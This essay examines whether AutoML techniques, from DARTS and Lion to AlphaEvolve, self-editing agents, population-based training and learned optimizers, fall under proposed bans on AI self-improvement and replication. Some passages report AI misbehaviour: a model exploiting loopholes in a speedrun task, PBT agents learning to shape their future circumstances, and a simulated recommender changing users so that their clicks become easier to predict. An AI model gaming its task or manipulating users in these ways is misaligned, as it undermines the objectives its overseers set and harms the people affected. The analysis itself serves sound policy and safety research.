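DARTS already worked this way on a small scale. Liu and colleagues searched with a network of 8 cells, then used the winning design to build a 20-cell network for the final CIFAR-10 test. They also used it in a 14-cell network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The error there was 26.7%, close to the 26.0% of a design that had taken 2,000 GPU-days to find. The search space stayed the same throughout. Yang and colleagues found that the number of cells, which people set, affected accuracy much more than the choice of cell did.

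A defender of the exemption can answer that the frontier model is capable because of its size and data, and that the search contributed very little. Limits on training would cover the size, so the search could stay exempt. The evidence so far mostly supports this, since the measured gains from searching well-drawn spaces have been small. But this argument depends on the search adding little, rather than on people having drawn the space, as the original argument did. The gain would have to be measured each time, because a search could add a lot even in a space drawn by people.

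Measurements on a small model may not settle the question for a large one. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 designs at two depths, some moved by as many as 18 places in the ranking. A lab that sampled its search space with small models and found little variation would therefore have only weak evidence about its frontier model. Small gains also matter more at frontier scale if they save computation. NVIDIA's search, with the training that followed it, kept about 95% of the parent model's average score with 62% of its weights. Scher and colleagues want to restrict efficiency research because of savings like these, which in this case came from a list of options that people wrote and could easily read.

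People can also add to the menu. Zoph and Le added two functions, maximum and sine, to the menu they used for text. The search did about as well as before, and the change did not make it a new kind of search. Adding attention to the DARTS menu would be just as short an edit, but it would let the search return types of network it could not produce before. An exemption for narrow spaces would therefore have to apply to a particular menu used on a particular size of model, and be reviewed when either changes. Even that would not work for a search over code, where the menu is a whole programming language.

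## Search over whole programs, where the space is no longer narrow

An architecture search selects from parts that people listed because they already knew they worked. In a program search, each candidate is a piece of code that can do anything the programming language allows, within limits people set on its inputs, outputs and running time. Nobody can picture every possible program the way an engineer can picture every outcome when listing a range of learning rates.

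### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove as much human design as they could. Their search at Google built complete learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by high school, leaving out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Each candidate program has three parts and need not contain a neural network. Setup fills the memory with starting values, Predict turns an example into an answer, and Learn receives the correct label and may change the memory.

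The search begins with a population of empty programs. In each cycle, it deletes the oldest program, draws ten at random, copies the one with the best score, and usually mutates the copy before adding it to the population. A mutation inserts or removes one instruction, rewrites one of the three parts at random, or changes a detail such as a constant. The score is the median result over a set of tasks small enough for one processor core to test thousands of programs a second. Because the mutations are random, only the scores guide the search.

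In one experiment, the search had to find a program that matched data generated by small neural networks. When all the data came from one network, the winning program contained that network's weights as constants. With data from 100 networks, hard-coding the weights no longer worked, and the search found backpropagation, the standard way of computing a neural network's gradients. Real and colleagues had made the search easier by supplying only the operations that such a network needs.

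A second experiment removed that help and used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved algorithm beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs it had not seen during the search. After tuning, the best evolved algorithm reached 84.06% accuracy on the full-sized photographs, compared with 82.22% for the two-layer network. The evolved algorithm added noise to its inputs and normalized its gradients, as human-designed algorithms often do. When programs were allowed only ten passes through a small data set, ones that lowered their own learning rate over time emerged in all 30 runs, compared with 3 of 30 when they were allowed a hundred passes. A program search can therefore tune hyperparameters that no one has listed.

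In the DARTS space, random search had nearly matched the purpose-built methods, which suggested that people had done most of the designing beforehand. That explanation fails for search over whole programs, where only about one random program in ten million was acceptable even for fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that task, and on harder problems random search found no acceptable program.

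The results were still modest. Researchers had been training two-layer networks for decades, and the programs could not express convolutions, because the language had no loops and handled one example at a time. The enormous search space produced far weaker algorithms than the narrow DARTS space did, so the size of a search space is a poor predictor of how strong its results will be.

### Lion, an optimizer that people finished

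Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, still searched over code but required every candidate program to be an optimizer. Each program took a model's weights, their gradient, a learning rate and two variables that stored information from earlier steps, and returned an update to the weights. It could combine 45 mathematical functions in any number of statements, so the number of possible programs was infinite.

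The search started from AdamW, a widely used version of Adam, and mutated it much as AutoML-Zero mutated its programs. Starting from a good program mattered, because the best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. The search scored each candidate by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days.

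Programs that did well on small models did not always do well on large ones. In half of 50 searches, new programs began early on to do better on the small tasks but worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the small ones, and tested those that beat the baseline there on a task a hundred times larger than the small ones.

The winner had twelve statements once software had stripped out lines with no effect. People then cut it to six. They deleted a hyperbolic cosine whose output the next step overwrote, and an arcsine and a clipping step that made no difference to quality. They also noticed that three lines, which squared a number, took the square root and divided the original number by the result, did nothing except find its sign. Two averaging steps became one. (The program's constants multiply to about 0.997, but the published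 default is 0.99.) With $g_t$ for the gradient, $m_t$ for a running average of past gradients, $\alpha$ for the learning rate and $\rho$ for a setting that shrinks large weights, the result is

$$u_t = \operatorname{sign}\big(0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t\big), \qquad m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,(u_t + \rho\, w_t)$$

Apart from the shrinkage, every weight moves by the same amount and only the direction varies. Chen and colleagues named the optimizer Lion. It uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average for each weight instead of two.

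Lion's advantage varied widely. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a mid-sized vision transformer from 75.48% to 77.44%, but improved the older ResNet-50 by only 0.11 points. On a large Google photo collection, it matched AdamW with as little as a fifth of the computation. That fivefold saving equals nearly a year and a half of progress at the threefold annual rate Scher and colleagues assume. The gains on large language models were much smaller. At 7.5 billion weights, Lion averaged 61.7 on 21 language-understanding tasks, compared with 61.3 for another standard optimizer, and on some large datasets its difference from AdamW was not statistically significant. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers for language models, therefore recommends testing discovered optimizers especially carefully at full scale.

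Lion also shows what a narrow space can exclude. Earlier searches fixed how an optimizer tracks past gradients, so they could not have found Lion however long they ran. A freer search, though, produces many candidates that are broken or hard to check. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff between expressivity and reliability, and tries to reduce it with a special-purpose language in which every program is a well-formed optimizer.

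### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve replaces blind mutation with a language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *AlphaEvolve*. The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change and supplies a function that scores the result. The system draws an earlier program from a database and asks a Gemini model to propose edits to it, giving the model other programs and their scores as examples. It then applies the edits, runs and scores the new program, and stores it for later rounds if it is promising.

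A single edit can combine changes that once belonged to separate methods, architecture search and hyperparameter search. In an illustrative example, the code defines an image classifier, and one proposal adds layers to the network and a penalty on large weights to the optimizer. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines at a time, in any programming language, as long as software can score the outcome.

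AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to AI training was speeding up a kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chip) that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The chip works through each multiplication in tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices. Engineers had either run an automatic search for each shape or written general rules by hand. AlphaEvolve found a better general rule by searching on half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and the other half was used to check the result. The kernel ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

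Those two figures imply how much of the training time the kernel had taken. If it took a fraction $f$, and "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, then

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{1.23}\right) = 0.01, \qquad f \approx 0.053$$

Even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%, so AlphaEvolve would have to find much larger savings elsewhere. Saving engineers' time may have mattered more. Novikov and colleagues report that days of automated experiments replaced months of work, though Google DeepMind put it at weeks in its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

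This is a case of a model speeding up the training of its own family. Gemini 2.0 models proposed the code, and Google put it into the production system that trains Gemini. This did not change the models that wrote the code, but it made their successors slightly faster to train. Novikov and colleagues describe it as Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, optimizing "its own training process". They call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. But AlphaEvolve also works better with a stronger underlying model, so a better Gemini can improve the search for ways to train the next Gemini faster.

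Proposed rules differ on whether they cover the kernel. ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs would cover it only if a 1% saving counts as a major role. A cap counted in FLOP would not capture the saving, because the chips perform the same operations in less time. The MIRI draft's research restrictions cover the kernel because they extend to the efficiency of developing AI.

AlphaEvolve's other results at Google were also mostly about efficiency. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for the transformer's central operation, by 32% in one model Google was running for users. It also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, although other design software later found the same waste independently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the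 next generation of TPUs, and reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. AlphaEvolve has been generally available to Google Cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

People still supply the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. That is much more supervision than an overnight tuner receives, but the experts were specifying what to search for, not approving each program.

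### Agents that edit training code

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which applies the same idea on one graphics processor. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* describes its three main files. One stays fixed. An AI agent edits the second, which holds the training code for a small language model, and a person edits the third, which holds instructions in ordinary English. The agent changes the code, trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks the score on held-out text, keeps or discards the change, and starts again.

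The original project had about 630 lines of code. The agent can change the model's size, its architecture, the optimizer or the learning rate, so its search space includes most of what the older methods searched separately. Each experiment takes five minutes, so the agent completes twelve an hour and roughly a hundred overnight. For an engineer, leaving it to run overnight is much like doing the same with a hyperparameter tuner.

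Public evidence is limited. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lutke, reported a 19% better validation score on a custom model after one night, according to Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch*. That figure doesn't show how an ordinary tuner would have done in the same time. In Ferreira and colleagues' benchmark, the best code-editing model only came close to an ordinary tuner, so an agent with a much wider search space does not necessarily use it well.

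### Agents that edit themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine*, by Zhang, Hu, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2025), describes a program that edits its own code. They named it after a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a machine that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so they test each change on programming problems instead.

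The system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus Python code that gives it tools and instructions. At each step, it picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive even if it scores lower, because a change that lowers the score now may lead to a better agent later.

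After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view files by line range, to make smaller edits, and to try a problem several times and pick the best answer. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

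Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-modification contributed to the gains. When the original agent did all the editing, so the editor never improved, progress slowed early. This is direct evidence of recursion, though only within 80 rounds and on programming problems. The improvements also carried over when the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, with the original agent scoring 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

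The language model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for maintaining the archive and the method of choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits. But Python can express any computation, and they say that such a system could eventually rewrite the code that trains its own language model. They left that for later work because of the cost and complexity.

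*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Hyperagents* (2026), a project from Meta, goes further by making the improvement process itself editable. The Darwin Gödel Machine practices programming and relies on the fact that editing itself is also a programming task. An agent that got better at some other task would not necessarily get better at editing itself.

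A hyperagent is one editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the next version of both. The objective is still a score on assigned tasks, but the search space now includes the method for proposing changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains across several domains. The approach further shrinks the part of the system that stays fixed, Yudkowsky's protected interpreter.

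### Inventing a method and improving a program

Most of these successes began with a working program and a score that software could compute. Open-ended research often lacks such a score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the output, rejected both results. This is only early evidence, from a sample of two papers.

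Public contests to train a model as fast as possible show a similar split. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts four recent improvements credited to AI systems in one such contest, which is based on a small language model. It contrasts them with deeper human contributions such as Muon, a new optimizer that cut training time by 21%.

Models do better when the target is precise. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models modified an image network to reach 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 did best, and was also the most inclined to exploit loopholes in the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a larger task, in which Sol carried out the later stages of training for Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026)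 places both models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

A ban only on machines that invent new paradigms would therefore cover little in these results, but a ban on AI that makes AI cheaper to train would already apply to AlphaEvolve.

### Does the AutoML label decide anything?

AutoML-Zero has "AutoML" in its name, and Google published Lion's code in its AutoML repository. AlphaEvolve can reasonably be called AutoML too, at least for its kernel work, because engineers already used automatic tuners for that job. Autoresearch also fits, since it adjusts a training program to improve a validation score. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents fit less well. They could be described as searches over agent designs, but the agent being redesigned also carries out the search.

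| System | What the search can rewrite | What proposes changes | What sets the score | Does the searcher improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | A whole learning algorithm | Random mutation | Results on small tasks | No |
| Lion search | An optimizer | Random mutation | Validation results of small models | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Blocks of code that a user marks | Gemini models | A function the user writes | Indirectly, through later Gemini models |
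| Autoresearch | A small model's training code | An AI agent | Validation score after five minutes | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The agent | Programming benchmarks | Yes, except for the model's weights |
| Hyperagents | The agent and its method of improvement | The agent | Results on assigned tasks | Yes, including the method |

ControlAI's definition groups the systems differently than their labels or the width of their search spaces would. The rule does not cover AutoML-Zero or the Lion search, even though both search spaces are infinite, because the changes are proposed by mutation code that people wrote and not by a found system. It could cover Zoph and Le's controller, which chooses from a short list of options. The last four systems in the table all use language models, and the rule would cover them if the language models' role were large enough.

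Knowing that people call a system AutoML is therefore of little help in assessing it. Lion came from blind mutation and may save a lab more computation than AlphaEvolve's kernel did, which matters if the concern is efficiency. The last column of the table matters more to people worried about a feedback loop, and systems that could reasonably be called AutoML differ in that column.

The number of possible programs is unlimited, so a program search can be narrow only in what the code is allowed to do. Lion's search could produce only optimizers, whatever functions they contained. Autoresearch has a looser limit, which depends on the file the agent may edit. If a lab gave the agent the training code for the agent's own successor, the "No" in the table would no longer be true, even if the keep-or-discard loop stayed the same.

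## Copying and selecting weights in population-based training

Population-based training (PBT) keeps the training code the same and copies the weights of its best models while they are still training. The search that found Lion instead copied and altered code, and it threw away the weights of the small models it trained. The wording of a ban on AI replication might cover PBT, even though nobody would think of applying such a ban to an ordinary learning-rate search.

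### One round with four workers

Jaderberg and colleagues start with a group of workers, each a program that trains one model, and give the models different random weights and hyperparameters. After a stretch of ordinary training, each worker scores its model and compares the score with the others. A worker near the bottom replaces its model's weights and hyperparameters with copies of a stronger model's. It then changes the copied hyperparameters at random, typically multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training. In one common version, workers in the bottom fifth copy from workers in the top fifth.

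Suppose the engineer trains four cat-and-dog classifiers this way, and only the weakest copies from the strongest each time. The first round might go like this:

| Worker | Learning rate | Validation accuracy | Action | Next learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 81% | Keeps its weights | 0.010 |
| B | 0.003 | 88% | Keeps its weights | 0.003 |
| C | 0.001 | 84% | Keeps its weights | 0.001 |
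| D | 0.030 | 62% | Loads B's weights and draws 1.2 | 0.003 × 1.2 = 0.0036 |

D loses everything it learned at 0.030 and resumes at 88%. Suppose D leads with 91% after the next stretch and A is last. A loads D's weights, draws 0.8, and continues at 0.0036 × 0.8 = 0.00288. Three of the four models now descend from B's original weights. In the family trees that Jaderberg and colleagues drew for two of their experiments, every final model descended from a single starting model.

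If A's model finishes best, its weights will have trained at a rate of 0.003, then 0.0036, then 0.00288. PBT has found a schedule, whereas ordinary tuning usually finds one setting for the whole run. With ten possible rates and 20 stretches of training, there are $10^{20}$ schedules, too many to try one by one. PBT finds a good one in about the time of a single training run, though it needs enough machines to train the whole population at once.

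Jaderberg and colleagues use a toy problem to show why copying the weights matters. Two workers each try to bring two weights, both starting at 0.9, down to zero. The score is 1.2 minus the sum of the squared weights. One worker's settings let it shrink only the first weight and the other's only the second, so if they work separately, both stop at about $1.2 - 0.9^2 = 0.39$. If the weaker worker regularly copies the stronger one's weights and then slightly changes its own settings, the progress on each weight adds up and the workers reach the maximum score, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

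### Results from game agents to language models

The original experiments compared PBT with random search, using the same number of workers for each, on agents that learn games from rewards. On a set of three-dimensional maze and memory tasks, PBT raised the average from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games, where PBT also tuned how heavily agents weighed an internal reward, the average rose from 147% to 181%. On small StarCraft II tasks, it rose only from 36% to 39%.

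In English-to-German translation, PBT raised the test BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.30 with a heavily hand-tuned schedule to 22.65. The learning-rate schedule it found was much like the hand-tuned one. For networks that generate small images, PBT raised the Inception score, which measures how recognizable and varied the images are, from 6.45 to 6.89.

Copying only the hyperparameters to avoid a replication ban would lose much of the benefit of population-based training (PBT). On four of the maze and memory tasks, with 20 workers, full PBT, which copies both weights and hyperparameters, averaged 68.4. Copying only the weights gave 55.3 and copying only the hyperparameters gave 43.4, both below random search at 57.5.

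Waymo, the self-driving car company, used PBT to train a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Chen (2019) reports in *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* that this network raised 24% fewer false alarms than the hand-tuned version while still finding over 99% of pedestrians. The search used half as much computation as a random parallel search. Every model had to be scored every 15 minutes, so Waymo spread each evaluation over hundreds of machines in Google's data centers. Waymo then built PBT into its standard tools and applied it to many other models. Waymo (2020) later used a related method to choose how to alter lidar data for training.

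Researchers have since applied PBT to language models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple trained eight copies of a model with four billion weights on logic puzzles that software can check. Starting from well-tuned settings, the eight averaged 77.6% on test puzzles, compared with 75.4% for eight independent runs, and the best model from each group did about equally well. Starting from poor settings, the independent runs fell to 40.9%, while PBT reached 76.4%. Copying without the random changes still reached 70.1%.

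PBT's main weakness is that it greedily favors whichever model is ahead now, so a model whose settings would do better later may be eliminated first. Chen describes two remedies: letting models compete only within small groups and giving unusual models a bonus. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) links the greediness to how often the models compete. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) adjusts the length of training between competitions by restarting a small population and reusing what it learned. The same paper also describes PB2, a 2020 variant that chooses new hyperparameters with a Gaussian process instead of at random.

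### Being copied and copying oneself

Read literally, the Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, could catch PBT twice, because PBT copies models and the copies then become better than the originals. The statement counts exact copies and requires human approval, which nobody gives for each copy in PBT. The picture-generating experiment had 45 workers that each compared scores about 200 times. If the bottom nine copied a stronger model each time, that makes

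$$9 \times 200 = 1{,}800$$

copies in one experiment.

ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs is also harder to dismiss here than for random search. People wrote the program that manages the copying, but B's classifier is a found system, and copying its weights into D immediately raised D's accuracy from 62% to 88%. ControlAI could reply that B's classifier only labeled photographs and did nothing to D.

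Biologists and philosophers have had a similar argument about genes. Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, distinguishes this weak sense, in which some mechanism copies a thing, from a stronger one, in which the thing replicates itself. The weak sense is broad enough to include human thumbs, while even genes may not meet the strong one. The geneticist Richard Lewontin objected that genes cannot make themselves, because a complex machinery of proteins makes them using existing genes as models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) compares that machinery to a photocopier, which does all the copying while people look only at the page.

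A ban that used the weak sense would cover every model backup, so the Beijing statement presumably means the strong one. The word "itself" supports that reading. In the strong sense, the classifiers in PBT don't replicate, since they only output labels such as "cat" or "dog". But the biology also gives a reason for caution, because natural selection works on genes even though other molecules copy them.

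### Testing the case for an exemption

A defender of PBT can argue that the scheduling software does the copying without the models' involvement, and that the copies are fixed in number and stay on assigned machines.

The argument about the scheduler fits some versions better than others. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) describes a service at DeepMind and Google in which a central controller makes every decision and workers get their next task from it. The original method has no such controller, and neither does Xu and colleagues' version, where each worker reads the others' scores from shared storage and applies the copying rule on its own. The argument still holds for these versions, because the worker is an ordinary program that runs the model, and the model has no access to the rule. It would fail if the model made the choice.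 Xu and colleagues suggest that a language-model agent could eventually decide which models to copy and what to change, though their early trials of this were fragile. If that agent ran on one of the models in the population, the model could select itself for copying.

It is not quite true that the models have no part in the copying. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, summarize Dawkins's distinction between passive replicators, which have no influence on their chance of being copied, and active ones, which do. Weights in PBT are active, because they determine the score and the score determines who gets copied. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical treatment of PBT, makes the link explicit. In its version, when a worker is due for replacement, the chance of copying model $j$, with score $F_j$, is

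$$P(j) = \frac{e^{F_j}}{\sum_k e^{F_k}}$$

A photo classifier becomes more likely to be copied only by labeling photographs better, which is what the engineer wants. A more accurate defense would be that the models can affect the copying only through their scores.

Backups and load balancing also copy weights without anyone approving each copy. A backup program saves every model on its list, regardless of how well it performs. Load balancing starts copies of a model on more machines when many people are using it and shuts them down when demand falls.

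| Process | Does the model's quality affect how often software copies it? | Do the copies go on changing? | Can the number of running copies grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | No | No | No |
| Load balancing | Yes, through demand | No | Yes |
| PBT | Yes, through the score | Yes, through further training | No |

All three would have trouble meeting the requirement that copies stay on assigned machines. Li and colleagues built their service for shared clusters, where a more important job can push a worker off its machine, and they keep saved weights in storage that other workers can reach. Load balancing deliberately puts copies on new machines. A regulator worried about escape would do better to ask whether the copies can leave the computers and storage that the developer controls. PBT passes that test as easily as a backup does, but this depends on how the developer set up the network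 rather than on the algorithm.

Only the number of models in training is fixed. Each worker also saves its weights during training, and Li and colleagues, who warn of the "exploding size of saved checkpoints", provide an optional cleanup program. In Xu and colleagues' system, saved weights can return to training, because a failing worker can copy a model from earlier in the run as well as a current one. A fixed population also doesn't limit how far one model's descendants can spread within it, as the family trees show. But it does prevent runaway growth, which is presumably the purpose of a replication ban, and in that respect PBT is safer than load balancing.

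A fixed population also affects how to count computation under MIRI's draft treaty. Xu and colleagues' eight learners used 2,112 chip-hours on the puzzles in total, but the training behind any one final model took only about 264, because most of the rest went into models that workers overwrote or that trained alongside it. Adding up all the trials would therefore overstate each model's training about eightfold, even though searches that carry weights forward seemed the strongest case for adding them up.

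PBT is the only one of these processes that copies weights selectively and then keeps changing them. This combination fits Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in reproductive success. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) endorse a distinction by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry between "breeder" settings, which people control, and open "ecosystem" settings. PBT is a breeder setting, because the engineer writes the score and can stop the run. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle against a critic who thinks they overstate how close dangerous AI evolution is. They are concerned about uncontrolled evolution, so their argument gives little reason to ban the photo tuner.

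### Traits that nobody scored

PBT can still spread unintended traits because it copies a whole set of weights at once. If B's classifier happens to mislabel black cats photographed at night, D inherits the fault. Ordinary tuning can also pick a model with a hidden fault, but PBT selects many times in one run and selects the weights directly.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this changes what models learn. In one experiment, an agent played a repeated game against its own previous move, choosing each turn to cooperate or defect. Defecting always added half a point on the current turn but subtracted a full point on the next, so a steady cooperator averaged 0 per turn and a steady defector −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to maximize only their score on the current turn, and under ordinary training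 they learned to defect, as intended.

Adding PBT to tune the learning rate, without changing the reward, often led agents in large populations to cooperate. PBT compared agents by their reward on the last turn of each training interval, when steady cooperators earned more than steady defectors, so it copied the cooperators. By cooperating, the agents gave up present reward to improve their own future circumstances, which the training was supposed to prevent.

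A simulated news recommender shows why that could matter. The system was scored on how accurately it predicted which articles people would click. It could raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users until their clicks were easier to predict. With PBT, accuracy improved faster than with ordinary training, but users' interests also shifted faster and further. This extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, and among weak recommenders PBT caused less shift than ordinary training. Because Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations changed users, it does not establish how large the effect would be on a real news site.

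Cooperation can arise without copying weights, so a ban on copying would not remove the problem. Krueger and colleagues got similar cooperation from a different outer loop that copied nothing, and sometimes from a simple learning method with no outer loop. Moving agents between separate copies of the game, so that an agent did not benefit from its own earlier moves, nearly eliminated cooperation in most cases, but it did not work well in the news simulation.

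Selection can also spread traits that merely accompany success. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), language-model agents traded in an artificial market, and new agents with altered copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. The population developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. The agents inherited prompts rather than weights, so the result applies to PBT only by analogy. The experiment deliberately included a trait tied to success, but such links may be harder to anticipate elsewhere, according to the paper.

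For the cat-and-dog classifiers, the worst outcome is probably that they all share a blind spot. They can't change which photographs arrive next, so they can't take the recommender's shortcut. A language model that acts through tools has many more ways to raise its score. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which AI systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow. In PBT, people already let a formula make that decision, so they control the result only to the extent that the score measures what they want.

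## Learned optimizers, including ones that train themselves

Population-based training adjusts the settings of a fixed update rule, whereas a learned optimizer's update rule is itself learned through training. Researchers have used learned optimizers to train other learned optimizers, and in one experiment ten learned optimizers with random starting weights trained one another. These systems fit the literal words "AI that improves itself" more closely than anything else in AutoML, so they are a good test of whether those words describe what a ban should cover.

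### A formula and a network in the same place

Adam, the hand-written rule that researchers usually compare new optimizers with, replaces the plain gradient in the weight update with a fraction built from two running averages, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + 10^{-8}}$$

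The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. On the first step, the fraction is the gradient divided by its own size, so a weight with a gradient of 2 and a weight with a gradient of 0.002 both move by almost exactly the learning rate, $\alpha$. People chose every term in the formula, and anyone can use it to work out why a weight moved.

A learned optimizer puts a small neural network in place of the fraction. In a simple design that Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, use as a baseline, the network reads a list of numbers $x_t$ about one weight, such as its gradient and running averages, and returns a direction $d_t$ and a size $s_t$:

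$$(d_t, s_t) = f_\varphi(x_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - 0.001\, d_t\, e^{0.001\, s_t}$$

The same network updates every weight in turn, so it can train models of any size. As before, $\varphi$ stands for the optimizer's own weights.

The optimizer that Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2016 was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, so it could take earlier gradients into account. It worked on somewhat larger networks than the one it was trained on, but failed when the researchers changed the activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Poor performance on tasks unlike those used in training has been the field's main problem ever since.

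### Meta-training and the trouble with long runs

Meta-training finds $\varphi$. A program draws a task $\tau$ (a model, a data set and random starting weights), lets the current optimizer train that model for $N$ steps, and looks at the resulting loss. It then changes $\varphi$ so that the loss would have been lower, and draws another task. The goal is

$$\min_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[L_\tau\big(w_N(\varphi)\big)\big]$$

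Many researchers use the average loss over the whole run instead of the final loss. The choice of data matters too. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), an optimizer that was meta-trained on training loss lowered it faster than existing methods but did poorly on test data.

The obvious way to improve $\varphi$ is to compute the gradient of the final loss by working backwards through all $N$ steps. The effect of an early step on the final weights is then a product with one factor for each later step:

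$$\frac{\partial w_N}{\partial w_k} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{N} \frac{\partial w_i}{\partial w_{i-1}}$$

If each factor stretches a small change by 1%, the change becomes about 440 million times larger over 2,000 steps. If each factor shrinks it by 1%, almost nothing is left. The gradient is therefore either enormous and erratic or close to zero, and real training runs are often far longer than this.

One remedy is evolution strategies, which needs no backward pass. The program adds a small random change $\varepsilon_i$ to $\varphi$, trains a model, subtracts the same change, trains again, and compares the two losses. Over $P$ such pairs, with $\sigma$ for the typical size of the changes, the estimated gradient is

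$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \varepsilon_i\,\big[L(\varphi+\varepsilon_i) - L(\varphi-\varepsilon_i)\big]$$

This averages out the erratic behavior, but each pair requires two training runs. Versions that use less compute update $\varphi$ every 50 steps or so instead of after the full run.

Huang and colleagues point out that meta-training is also wasteful because it keeps restarting from step zero. Errors accumulate during a run, so a half-trained optimizer tends to handle the early steps well and fail later. Their method saves the model at the point of lowest loss and usually resumes from there. This alone made meta-training unstable, so they also train the new optimizer to imitate a hand-written one at first, then gradually phase out the imitation.

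### VeLO and the tests that followed

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) took the approach much further at Google. In VeLO, a recurrent network receives summary figures for each block of weights in the model, along with the loss and the fraction of the run completed. The network then generates the weights of a tiny second network, which computes the updates for that block. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months.

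VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. These tasks resembled the ones in meta-training, and VeLO performed worse outside that range. It lagged behind hand-written optimizers on models above roughly 500 million weights and on runs approaching 200,000 steps, and it was unstable on a language model with eight billion weights. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand in place.

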